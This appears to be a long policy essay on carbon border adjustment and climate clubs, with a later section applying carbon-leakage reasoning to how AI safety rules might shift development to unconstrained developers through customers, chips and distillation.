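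Clausing and colleagues answer part of this complaint. They find that steel and aluminium plants in poorer countries emit no more per tonne, on average, than those in richer ones, so the charge doesn't systematically penalise countries for being poor. Individual countries can still lose, as India's producers do in the model, by $79 million, because their metal is relatively carbon-intensive.

Mozambique is among the countries most exposed to the charge, but Clausing and colleagues, in an earlier version of their paper, expected its aluminium to gain an advantage because the smelters run largely on hydropower. The EU's current rules give them little credit for this because the charge on aluminium leaves out emissions from electricity, which make up 77% of the emissions from aluminium production worldwide.

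The cost of measuring emissions also falls hardest on small producers in countries with few qualified verifiers. Donors can help, as the EU has by supporting Malaysia's carbon accounting systems. The EU could also return the revenue to poorer exporting countries, but Mehling and colleagues note that it proposed to spend the money on running the mechanism and repaying its pandemic debt. Exempting the poorest countries would be simpler, but it would encourage traders to route other countries' steel through them.

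The accusation of protectionism is partly right, because the border charge helps domestic producers at consumers' expense, as an ordinary tariff does. In the model by Clausing and colleagues, adding the charge makes European producers $1 billion better off and European consumers about $1.45 billion worse off. Unlike an ordinary tariff, it also rewards cleaner foreign producers and cuts global emissions by a further 1.3 million tonnes. How protectionist it looks will also depend on whether the EU actually withdraws free allowances.

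Widening the charge would worsen the conflict. Campolmi and colleagues find that covering all industries would prevent much more leakage but impose large losses on the EU's trading partners. The ten BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil, have already rejected border charges as "unilateral, punitive and discriminatory".

Threats of retaliation have worked before. The EU tried to apply its carbon price to international flights but backed down after other countries objected strongly, according to Mehling and colleagues. In October 2026, the United States began examining whether CBAM is a trade barrier (Euronews, *US probes eu carbon border tax over potential trade barriers*, 2026). In November, Euronews reported growing opposition worldwide ahead of the UN climate summit (*Europe's climate tax risks opening a new trade war with India at COP31*, 2026).

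Some governments are trying to make border charges easier to comply with. At the previous summit, COP30 in Brazil, several formed the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, which aims to align how countries measure emissions. This could spare a steelworks from keeping separate emissions accounts for Britain and the EU, but it wouldn't resolve the argument over who should pay. So far the EU has not backed down the way it did over aviation. On 1 December its negotiators agreed to extend the charge to more products, while the WTO case was still open.

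## Making market access conditional on other countries' rules

CBAM charges for the emissions in imported goods but leaves foreign governments free to do nothing about the rest of their emissions. A country with a large market can ask for more by making access depend on what those governments do. In one economic model, the threat of trade penalties cuts global emissions by 13% to 28%, while carbon border taxes add a cut of only 1.3%. No group of countries has yet used such penalties to spread carbon pricing. Governments have used similar conditions to protect the ozone layer, make flying safer and fight money laundering. Those conditions often worked, but meeting them cost much less than a high carbon price would.

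### A matching charge, a penalty tariff and exclusion

Suppose a country with no carbon price sells the EU €20 billion of goods a year, including a million tonnes of steel. Making each tonne of that steel emits 2 tonnes of CO2. The EU could charge importers of the steel what an EU mill would pay for the same emissions, as CBAM will once free allocation ends. It could put a 3% tariff on everything the country sells to it. Or it could refuse the goods altogether.

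| Instrument | What is at stake each year | How to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching charge on steel | €151 million | Make cleaner steel, or price carbon at home |
| 3% penalty tariff on all goods | €600 million | The government adopts the required policy |
| Exclusion | €20 billion of sales | The producer or the government meets the rule |

A steelworks can reduce the matching charge by itself, but it can't reduce the penalty tariff. Neither can a shirt-maker in the same country, who pays the tariff even though shirts contribute little to the problem. Both therefore have a reason to press their government to change its policy.

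Nordhaus (2015) defends this bluntness in *Climate Clubs*. When a country doesn't limit its emissions, all of them harm other countries, including emissions from producing goods it never exports. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

### Why countries don't price carbon enough

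Suppose ten identical countries share the damage from climate change equally, and each tonne of CO2 causes $50 of damage worldwide, a figure economists call the social cost of carbon. A country that cuts a tonne prevents $5 of damage to itself and $45 to the other nine. This creates a free-rider problem, in which a country that considers only its own interest will spend up to $5 to cut a tonne, although the world would benefit from spending up to $50.

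In Nordhaus's simplest model, a self-interested country sets its carbon price at its share of world output multiplied by the social cost of carbon. Larger countries set higher prices because they bear more of the damage they cause. The global average is about 12% of the efficient price.

An agreement without penalties doesn't help much. If two of the ten countries act together, each will spend up to $10 a tonne, and both gain. If all ten agree to spend up to $50, one can leave, go back to $5, and still get most of the benefit, because the other nine will still spend up to about $45. The larger the group, the more a country saves by leaving. With identical countries, only groups of two or three are stable.

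Nordhaus's solution is a climate club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Members can reach the minimum price with a tax or an emissions market. The G7 countries set up a Climate Club in 2022, but it has no such tariff.

### When a country joins

A self-interested country joins the club if

extra abatement cost < its own climate benefit + the trade loss it avoids

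Suppose the club requires a carbon price of $50 a tonne, and one of the ten countries would have to cut 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year to comply. At an average cost of $25 a tonne, the cut would cost the country $2.5 billion. The world would gain $5 billion, but the country would receive only a tenth of that, or $0.5 billion. Joining would leave it $2 billion worse off, so without a penalty it would stay out.

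Suppose a country saves $2 billion a year by staying out of the club. It sells $80 billion of goods a year to club members, and each percentage point of tariff costs it 1% of that, or $0.8 billion. A 2% tariff costs it $1.6 billion, less than it saves by staying out. A 3% tariff costs it $2.4 billion, so it joins. If the club were smaller and bought only $40 billion of its goods, the tariff would have to exceed 5% for the country to join.

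The required tariff rises quickly with the carbon price. If the social cost of carbon is $100 per tonne and the club requires a carbon price of $100, the country must now cut perhaps 200 million tonnes at an average cost of $50 per tonne. Its total cost is $10 billion and its own benefit is $2 billion. The gap grows from $2 billion to $8 billion, and the tariff needed to close it rises from 2.5% to 10%.

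Nordhaus calculates whether the United States would benefit from joining the club, assuming a carbon price of $25, a 4% tariff, and that the other high-income countries are already members. The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club without the tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside with it. Most of this change comes from the $36.7 billion it would gain by taxing imports from countries still outside, which would disappear if every country joined. Even without that gain, the United States would be better off joining, because the tariff would cost it $15.6 billion as an outsider, more than the $8.2 billion advantage of staying out.

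### How large the tariff has to be

Nordhaus then modeled whether 15 countries and regions would join under four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, none joined. When he started the model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, which had no trade penalties, the group fell apart every time.

| Club's carbon price | Emissions cut if everyone joins | Tariff needed |
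|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2–3% |
| $25 | 18% | 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | about 5% |
| $100 | 72% | more than 10% |

The tariffs in the table achieve all or nearly all of the possible economic gains. When the club requires a carbon price of $100 a tonne, so many countries prefer to pay the tariff that the club stays small, which makes the tariff easier to bear. At medium tariffs, a required price of $100 even produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than a required price of $50.

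Countries join more readily if they trade a lot, emit little relative to their output and expect heavy climate damage. Across the combinations that included a tariff, Canada joined in 88% of cases, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa, which depends on coal, in 45%.

These results make the club look easy to form partly because Nordhaus's central estimate of the social cost of carbon was about $24. The US Environmental Protection Agency has since published much higher estimates, equivalent to about $156 for emissions in 2014. If the higher estimates are right, tariffs of the size he tested could still persuade many countries to join, but at a carbon price far below the efficient one.

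The model also assumes that non-members don't retaliate. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to forbid retaliation and to permit the tariffs, which would otherwise conflict with existing treaties because they apply to all of a country's goods. He warns that linking climate policy to trade could endanger an open trading system that took decades to negotiate.

### Border taxes and club penalties compared

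Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025) uses one model to examine the best possible design of each of the two approaches. The model covers 18 industries in 19 countries and regions, using 2014 data and a social cost of carbon of $156.

With border taxes, each government chooses the carbon tax and border taxes that are best for its own country. In the club, a few core members commit first, and the other countries then decide whether to join. Members penalise outsiders, who can retaliate with trade taxes of their own. The club's carbon price is the highest at which every country joins.

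| Policy | Carbon price | Cut in global CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested carbon taxes | varies | 5.4% |
| The same, plus border taxes | varies | 6.6% |
| Club started by the EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| Club started by the EU and US | $53 | 18.6% |
| Club started by the EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% |
| Efficient carbon price everywhere | $156 | 41.0% |

The border taxes cut the emissions that remain after the carbon taxes by 1.3%, which is 3.4% of the further cut that an efficient global carbon price would achieve. The largest club achieves about two-thirds of the efficient cut.

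Most of the difference comes from how much of a country's emissions each policy covers. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of CO2, of which 5 million come from making goods for Europe, and a carbon price would cut the emissions it covers by 20%. Even a perfect border charge would cut emissions by only 1 million tonnes. If the threat of penalties persuades the government to price carbon at home, the cut is 20 million tonnes, because the price also covers power stations, lorries and cement for local buildings. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's data, industries that trade relatively little produce over 80% of the world's emissions from production.

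Border taxes also make fuel cheaper for countries that don't tax carbon. Saudi Arabia's emissions rise by 11.5% with border taxes, compared with 4.8% with carbon taxes alone. In a club that includes every country, none can burn the cheaper fuel untaxed.

The border taxes in the model use industry averages, so they give an individual company no reason to become cleaner. CBAM can charge for a plant's actual emissions, so it should do somewhat better, but it still doesn't apply to goods that never cross a border.

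The result is consistent with Clausing and colleagues' finding that a border charge removes just over a quarter of Europe's leakage in steel and aluminium. A policy can limit leakage fairly well but make little difference to global emissions, because most emissions aren't leakage.

The club's success depends on each group of new members drawing in the next. When the EU and the United States start it with a carbon price of $53, Brazil, Canada, South Korea, Turkey and a group of smaller Eurasian countries join first, because they trade heavily with the founders. They then penalise outsiders too, which brings in Russia and much of Latin America. China joins in the fifth round, and India and Australia join in the sixth, when they face the threat of penalties in nearly every large market. Since everyone joins, no one pays a penalty. At a higher carbon price, some countries would stay out.

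Real governments would find this hard to do. The founders have to commit before anyone else does, and the United States has no national carbon price. The penalties are also harsh. Members tax outsiders' goods at the rates that serve their own interest, which come to about 17% on a typical product. If countries stopped joining halfway through the chain reaction, members and outsiders would end up taxing each other's goods. In a 2024 presentation of the work, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour warned that a club without China might split the world economy between East and West. So 28% is better read as an upper limit on what a well-run club could do than as a forecast.

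### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Like CO2, these chemicals do the same damage no matter which country releases them. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the protocol's trade rules aimed to bring every country into the treaty and to stop CFC production from moving to countries outside it.

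Members of the Montreal Protocol banned imports of the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and exports to them in 1993. They also agreed to ban imports from non-members of refrigerators, air conditioners and other products that contained the chemicals. A non-member could avoid the import bans if the members found that it was following the treaty's rules and had supplied data to show it, according to the text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

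The treaty also raised the possibility of banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Its technical experts advised against this in 1993 because the solvent often left no trace, and where it did, testing would have cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer justified. Members took the advice, so the rules covered only goods in which customs officers could find CFCs.

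South Korea is the best evidence that the threat of trade bans worked. Its own factories supplied 36% of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52% a year later, so it could probably have managed without imports. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, largely to countries that might have banned them. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1992, before members gave up on banning goods made with CFCs.

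Trade rules alone did not persuade most developing countries to join. Although the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, few apart from Mexico joined before 1990, when members agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' added costs. India and China had made clear that they would join only if they received enough money. The fund started with $160 million for 1991–93, plus $80 million for those two countries. By 1997, the treaty had 163 members.

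The OECD concludes that no one can separate the effect of the threat from that of the money. The joining condition helps explain why the combination worked. Substitutes for CFCs were cheaper than industry had predicted, so joining cost little, and the fund paid part of that cost. The penalty for staying out was large by comparison, because a country could lose both its supply of the chemicals and a much bigger export trade. Replacing coal, oil and gas costs far more than replacing CFCs, so the same threat would be less effective.

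### Airlines and banks

Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether other countries' aviation regulators meet international safety standards. If a regulator fails, airlines from that country can't start new services to the United States. Those already flying there can usually continue under closer inspection, but can't add routes. These limits apply even to airlines with excellent safety records, so those airlines have a strong reason to lobby their own governments to meet the standards.

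The United States downgraded India in January 2014 and restored its rating in April 2015, after India had strengthened its regulator. Mexico lost its rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023. Both governments wanted their ratings back and could regain them by hiring and training inspectors, which cost little compared with the value of flights to America. Both countries had also accepted the standards long before, so the United States was asking them to meet existing commitments rather than adopt a new policy.

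The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and it later added standards against the financing of terrorism. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere respond by checking transactions with those countries more closely or refusing them. The task force itself cannot fine or exclude anyone. In 2000 and 2001 it listed 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, and by October 2006 it had removed them all after they changed their laws and practices.

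Being on the Financial Action Task Force's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring appears to be costly for a country. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that it reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Some of that drop may be due to listed countries' other problems. A government can pass the required laws without catching many more criminals, so removal from the list is better evidence of new rules than of less money laundering.

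A threat to withhold access works best on countries that have a lot of access. The task force has had much less success with Iran and North Korea, which have been on its blacklist for more than a decade. Other sanctions had already cut both off from most of the world's banks, so they had little left to lose.

### What the record of treaties can show

These precedents are all well-known successes, so they are a poor sample. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of the effects of international treaties. According to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the review found that treaties have mostly failed to achieve what their drafters intended, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature negotiators can choose that showed potential to make other kinds of treaty more effective.

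This supports the case for penalties, but governments don't add penalties to treaties at random. Suppose ten countries have decided to stop using a chemical. They can safely sign a treaty with harsh penalties because they expect never to face them. Ten countries that plan to keep using the chemical will insist on a treaty without penalties. Emissions will then drop in the first group and not in the second, even if the penalties had no effect.

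The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because negotiators may add penalties where they expect cheating, which would make penalties look less useful than they are. The success of trade and finance treaties is also hard to interpret. They may succeed because members can withdraw the benefits from a country that breaks the rules, or because countries gain from trading anyway. A climate club would have the first advantage but not the second, since each member would still rather leave emissions cuts to others.

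### When rules spread without a threat

Sometimes companies follow a large market's rules everywhere without any pressure on their governments. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012, because the EU's rules so often spread this way. She gives five conditions:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its regulators have the expertise and powers to enforce their rules.
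- They choose to set strict rules.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers.
- Companies find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions.

When the EU required phones to use the USB-C charging port, Apple changed the iPhone worldwide. Keeping the old port for other countries would have meant making two versions, at extra cost and for little gain.

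Steel meets the first four conditions reasonably well but fails the last, as resource shuffling shows. The EU therefore can't rely on companies to spread its standard, and whatever influence its charge has had on carbon pricing abroad has come through governments. The American aviation programme avoids this problem by judging the national regulator, since a country would struggle to regulate safety competently for flights to the United States and carelessly for other flights.

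### What can defeat a threat

The target of a penalty can retaliate. Iverson (2024) argues in *Tiered Climate Clubs* that this is a particular danger for a small club, which has little trading power to deter it. He cites Böhringer and Rutherford, who studied whether the EU and China could have used trade sanctions to force the United States back into the Paris climate agreement and concluded that the country might be "too big to punish". The EU showed the same weakness in practice when it retreated from charging foreign airlines for carbon.

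Exporters may also be able to avoid the tariff by selling elsewhere. In the earlier example, a 3% tariff cost the country $2.4 billion, enough to make it join the club. Suppose it can sell half of its $80 billion of exports in other markets at prices only 1% lower. It then loses $1.2 billion to the tariff on the goods it still sells to the club and $0.4 billion to lower prices on the rest. The total of $1.6 billion is less than the $2 billion it would lose by joining, so it stays out. Gold and crude oil are easier to redirect than a part designed for one European carmaker.

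A threat must also be believable, but many sanctions hurt the country that imposes them. If Europe penalises Russian energy companies, for example, its own consumers pay more for energy. Nordhaus chose tariffs partly because a small tariff can benefit the country that charges it. Foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, so they bear part of the tax while the importing government collects all of it. This advantage disappears as the tariff rises, because buyers stop importing goods they wanted. Banning a product raises no revenue, and a country that depends on the product will hesitate to ban it. The ozone treaty's members gave up little by refusing CFCs from outsiders, because the main producers had joined and were developing substitutes.

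Countries can make a tariff threat more believable by asking for less. Iverson proposes a two-tier club in which the EU and the United States would set a high carbon price and other countries would avoid tariffs by charging a fixed fraction of it. The fraction would be just low enough that they comply rather than start a trade war. In his model the fraction is 43%, and the world achieves 32% of the efficient cut in emissions, compared with 9% under an ordinary club of the same two members and 7% when countries act alone. The EU and the United States also have more reason to raise their own price, because the other countries' prices rise with it.

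Iverson's 9% is far below the result for the EU and US in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, mainly because he assumes that no one else joins the ordinary club. In their model, each new member leads others to join until the club includes everyone. No one has tested which is closer to the truth, and whether others would join matters more than the exact size of the tariff.

A government can also attach conditions to market access it already grants. Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2025), in *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, suggest making the benefits of existing trade agreements depend on carbon pricing. They find that the countries that gain most from these agreements also produce more trade-related emissions, so losing the benefits would most hurt the countries with the most emissions to cut. But a country that signed an agreement without this condition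 could fairly object that its partners were changing the terms, and the partners' own exporters would lose if it left the agreement.

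## How AI development could move to unconstrained developers

Nobody has measured an AI leakage rate. The best evidence on any one channel concerns customers leaving. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and few of its customers seem to have left. Chips and copied knowledge probably matter more than customers. Copying can also reduce leakage, since a leader that slows down gives its imitators less to copy. How rivals would change their pace is the hardest part to predict.

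### Customers who lose a model

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to it and to the related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but considered the bypass minor. Its older models stayed on sale, and Fable returned on 1 July. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the arrangement that has developed since as a "de facto" licensing system, whose rules the administration has not published.

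The withdrawal is close to an experiment on lost sales, because a rule suddenly bound one developer and left its competitors alone. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) tracked what happened on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of competing models. It measured traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write:

| Week in June 2026 | Anthropic | Z.ai | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
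|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 released, then withdrawn) | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 (Z.ai releases GLM-5.2) | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% |

The analysis's conclusion that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, took Anthropic's lost share is doubtful, because Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model, within days of the order and would have won users anyway. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by only about 0.3 trillion tokens, while Z.ai's rose to about 2 trillion. Even if Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share of the growing total, it would have handled only about 1 trillion more tokens than it did. The zeros in the table are also wrong, since the same analysis shows an older Z.ai model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the traffic.

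Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order can't have caused the model's development. At most, the order brought it more users.

OpenRouter is also an unusual market. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Chinese companies already made OpenRouter's four most-used models in the week before the withdrawal. Token counts also understate the importance of expensive models. Anthropic has only about 12% of the platform's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026).

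Payment records show less movement. *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* uses spending by American businesses that are customers of the payment-card company Ramp. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, while OpenAI's stayed at about 39.5%. Only 5.8% of businesses that spend on AI used services like OpenRouter, and 93.2% of those also paid Anthropic. Anthropic's share then rose to 43.5% in July and, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 43.8% in August. These figures count a business as a customer however little it spends, so they would not show whether a business had moved half its work to a rival.

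Spending data from another card company, Slash, are consistent with a brief switch to OpenAI. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* reports that OpenAI received 49.9% of AI spending in June and Anthropic 47.6%, but that Anthropic's share rose to 67.9% in July. Total spending doubled that month, so OpenAI's revenue from these businesses still grew by about a quarter, while Anthropic's tripled. A few large bills can also distort the monthly figures. All other AI companies together received about 2.5% of the spending in June and even less in July, which is evidence against a rush to Chinese models.

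The withdrawal seems to have cost Anthropic few customers, but it was a weak test of whether restrictions drive customers away. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses depended on it, and they could fall back on Anthropic's older models. Even after its return, Fable made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, partly because it is expensive. A rule that withheld all of a developer's models for a year would give customers much more reason to leave.

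When Italy restricted ChatGPT in 2023, users got around the block instead of changing supplier. At the end of March, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. Rivals gained nothing from people who reached ChatGPT this way, because they remained OpenAI's users.

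Company bans on AI tools can have a similar effect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their employer had banned. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering an alternative pushes use into places where nobody can monitor it. This is a real drawback of restrictions, but it concerns where AI is used rather than where it is developed.

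### From replaced sales to new training

The replacement-share formula from the oil example, *s* × *e* ÷ (*s* × *e* + *d*), gives a rough idea of what a longer withdrawal could do. Here *s* is the unconstrained developers' share of the market, *e* is how readily they serve more customers when prices rise, and *d* is how readily customers do without. Serving customers takes chips, so *e* depends on whether rivals have any to spare. With invented but plausible values:

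| Situation | *s* | *e* | *d* | Replacement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rivals with spare chips | 0.3 | 4 | 0.5 | 71% |
| Large rivals short of chips | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 23% |
| Small rivals with spare chips | 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 44% |

The formula treats all AI services as interchangeable, which overstates how much business goes to unconstrained rivals. If 100 businesses lose access to a model, perhaps 60 switch to the same developer's older model, 25 move to another developer under the same rule, 10 choose an unconstrained rival and 5 go without. Competition economists call the fraction that goes to a particular rival the diversion ratio, which is 10% for the unconstrained rival in this example. A regulator could estimate this ratio by asking customers.

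Even if the replacement share is high, the revenue that rivals gain may pay for little new training. Gordon gives the price of a million output tokens as $50 for Fable 5 and $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. If a business moves $1 million of work from Fable to DeepSeek, DeepSeek receives only about $70,000. Suppose 60% of that pays for running the model and DeepSeek spends half of the rest on training its next one. Anthropic then loses $1 million in revenue, while DeepSeek's training budget grows by about $14,000. With an open-weight model, the developer may receive nothing, because the customer can run the model on its own computers.

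The sum would be much larger if the customer moved to a rival with similar prices. Money can also reach a rival through investors. AI companies spend heavily on training before they have the revenue to cover it, so investors' expectations may affect a rival's plans more than its current sales do. Gordon reports that Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the Monday after the order, and a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise capital for training. But Z.ai was also launching GLM-5.2 at the time, so the order may explain little of the rise.

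### Where companies sell and where they train

AI companies have often held products back from places with strict rules. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. In 2024, Meta withheld the image-handling versions of its Llama models from companies based in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. That year Apple said it would delay its new AI features on European iPhones because of EU competition law, and it released them in spring 2025.

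These cases show delayed sales to European customers, but none shows a developer training a more dangerous model somewhere else. The rules mostly concerned privacy and competition, so the cases are indirect evidence about the effects of safety requirements.

Companies threaten to leave a jurisdiction more often than they actually do. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the coming AI Act. Abiri lists this warning among the industry's arguments against regulation. Within days, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

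The size of the market explains much of this. Suppose a country's safety rules cost a developer $50 million a year to meet, mostly for tests and documents that cost the same however many people use the model. The developer would comply in a market where it earns $300 million a year, but would do better to withdraw from one a tenth that size, where it earns $30 million. The British economy is about a fifth the size of the EU's, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* says that Britain lacks "the EU's market-shaping power". Canada, also a smaller market, passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, and Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there instead of paying.

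A small country's weak leverage over AI developers mostly harms its own residents. If a developer withdraws from Britain but keeps selling the same model everywhere else, British users lose access to it without any increase in global risk. The more serious effect may be that a government afraid of losing its suppliers decides not to regulate at all.

No public record shows a frontier developer moving a training run abroad to escape a safety rule, but a response to export controls on chips suggests that it is possible. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data. There they used rented Nvidia chips that their company could not legally import into China, and then took the results home. When a rule makes it worthwhile, a developer can therefore move training across a border far more easily than a steelmaker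 can move a steelworks.

But developers can move to only a limited number of countries. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and that 30 of these offer the kind of chip AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's capacity in large AI computing clusters, and China has about 15%. A developer that wants to avoid both governments would struggle to find enough compute until other countries build more.

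Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that Alexander Pröll, an Austrian minister, responded to the June order by urging EU countries to explore bringing Anthropic to Europe, offering it "legal certainty, market access, capital". Pröll acknowledged that the idea would meet scepticism. Anthropic's researchers, investors and chips are largely American, and a European office would not exempt them from American export law.

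A slower response may come from foreign governments. Analysts whom Gordon interviewed expect some, especially in Asia and the Middle East, to fund their own models so that Washington can't cut off their access. This resembles the carbon channel in which companies build new plants abroad. South Korea was already funding a competition to develop Korean-language models, so the order strengthened an existing plan. Most such projects are far from the frontier, so they are unlikely to add much AI leakage soon.

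### Chips, power and money

If a safety rule makes a developer cancel a training run, someone else can buy or rent the chips it would have used, just as others burn the coal that Europe no longer buys.

The earlier formula for leakage through the fuel price, *f* × *d* ÷ (*f* × *d* + *e*), also applies here, with *f* as the unconstrained developers' share of chip use, *d* as how strongly their purchases respond to price, and *e* as how readily manufacturers change output. Manufacturers can't change output quickly. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, part of an American research institute that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, points out that almost all advanced AI chips come from a few factories of the Taiwanese company TSMC, which rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If *e* is 0.1, *d* is 1 and unconstrained developers use half of the chips, they get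 83% of the chips that constrained developers give up. If export controls keep *f* down to 0.1, the share falls to 50%.

That calculation measures where the chips go, but many of them would be used for work that has little to do with frontier training. A cloud company might use them to run existing chatbots, or a bank might use them to detect fraud. When AI companies have more customers than they can serve, freed chips are especially likely to be used for answering customers' questions.

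Electricity moves much less easily. If a developer gives up a grid connection in Virginia, a company in Beijing can't use it, although a less careful developer in Virginia could. Capital moves more freely, since some investors already own stakes in several AI developers and can move money between them if a rule makes one look less profitable. Nobody has published good data on how often safety rules lead them to do this.

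Evidence from American limits on the chips Chinese developers can buy shows how much inputs matter. Before November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the limits by renting Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

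This forecast describes a worst case, and the sources may have had reasons to exaggerate. Some Chinese developers can also use Chinese-made chips. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one difficult programming test by 62.1 to 58.6, relies on chips from Huawei. Smuggling is another source of chips. Gomes describes a network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, which is useful to a research team but far fewer than a frontier developer has.

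Still, if Moonshot's estimate is even half right, access to rented chips affects its pace far more than a few extra customers would. Whether a safety rule causes leakage through chips therefore depends on what other rules are in force. A safety rule that frees chips for any buyer could speed up unconstrained developers, but with effective export controls, the chips would mostly stay with companies that the first government can also regulate.

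### Copying the leader

A developer that can't legally buy from or hire from a leading AI company can still learn from its model through distillation, which requires only the model's answers to a large number of questions. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, but developers there can send the questions through accounts elsewhere.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July.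 An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

This disagreement matters a great deal for leakage, because if followers depend on copying, a rule that delays the leader's release delays them too. Suppose a leader would release a new model in January, and a follower could match it by May with distillation or by November on its own.

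| Delay to the leader | Leader releases | Follower catches up | Delay to the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January | May | None |
| 3 months | April | August | 3 months |
| 12 months | January of the next year | November | 6 months |

In the three-month case leakage is negative, because the constraint on the leader also slows a developer it doesn't cover. In the twelve-month case the follower stops waiting and finishes two months ahead of the leader. If the American official is right, followers would take a long time on their own, and a leader could be delayed substantially without being overtaken. If the other two are right, the follower might finish on its own in June or July instead of November, and slowing the leader would delay the follower by only a month or two.

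According to Gordon, DeepSeek has estimated that it is three to six months behind the best models. A company could trail by that much either because it copies or because it has fewer chips.

Slowing the leading developer slows copying only if it delays outsiders' access to the model. If a rule requires a developer to test a model but doesn't delay its release, followers can copy as much as before. Keeping a model inside the company prevents others from distilling it, but the developer may then use it to speed up its own research, which could also be risky.

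Abiri uses the speed of copying to argue against deregulation. If rivals catch up within months, a country that drops its safety rules to get ahead gains only a brief lead, and its adversaries soon copy the dangerous abilities it develops. The same reasoning supports some restraint by the leader. However, copying explains how a follower gets close to the leader, and is little help in predicting what the follower would do if there were nobody left to copy.

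Knowledge also spreads through published research and people. The MIRI team worries that even a few leading researchers moving to a country outside an agreement could greatly help that country's AI programme. It adds that research outside the agreement could reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, which would gradually make a limit on chips less effective.

### Open weights

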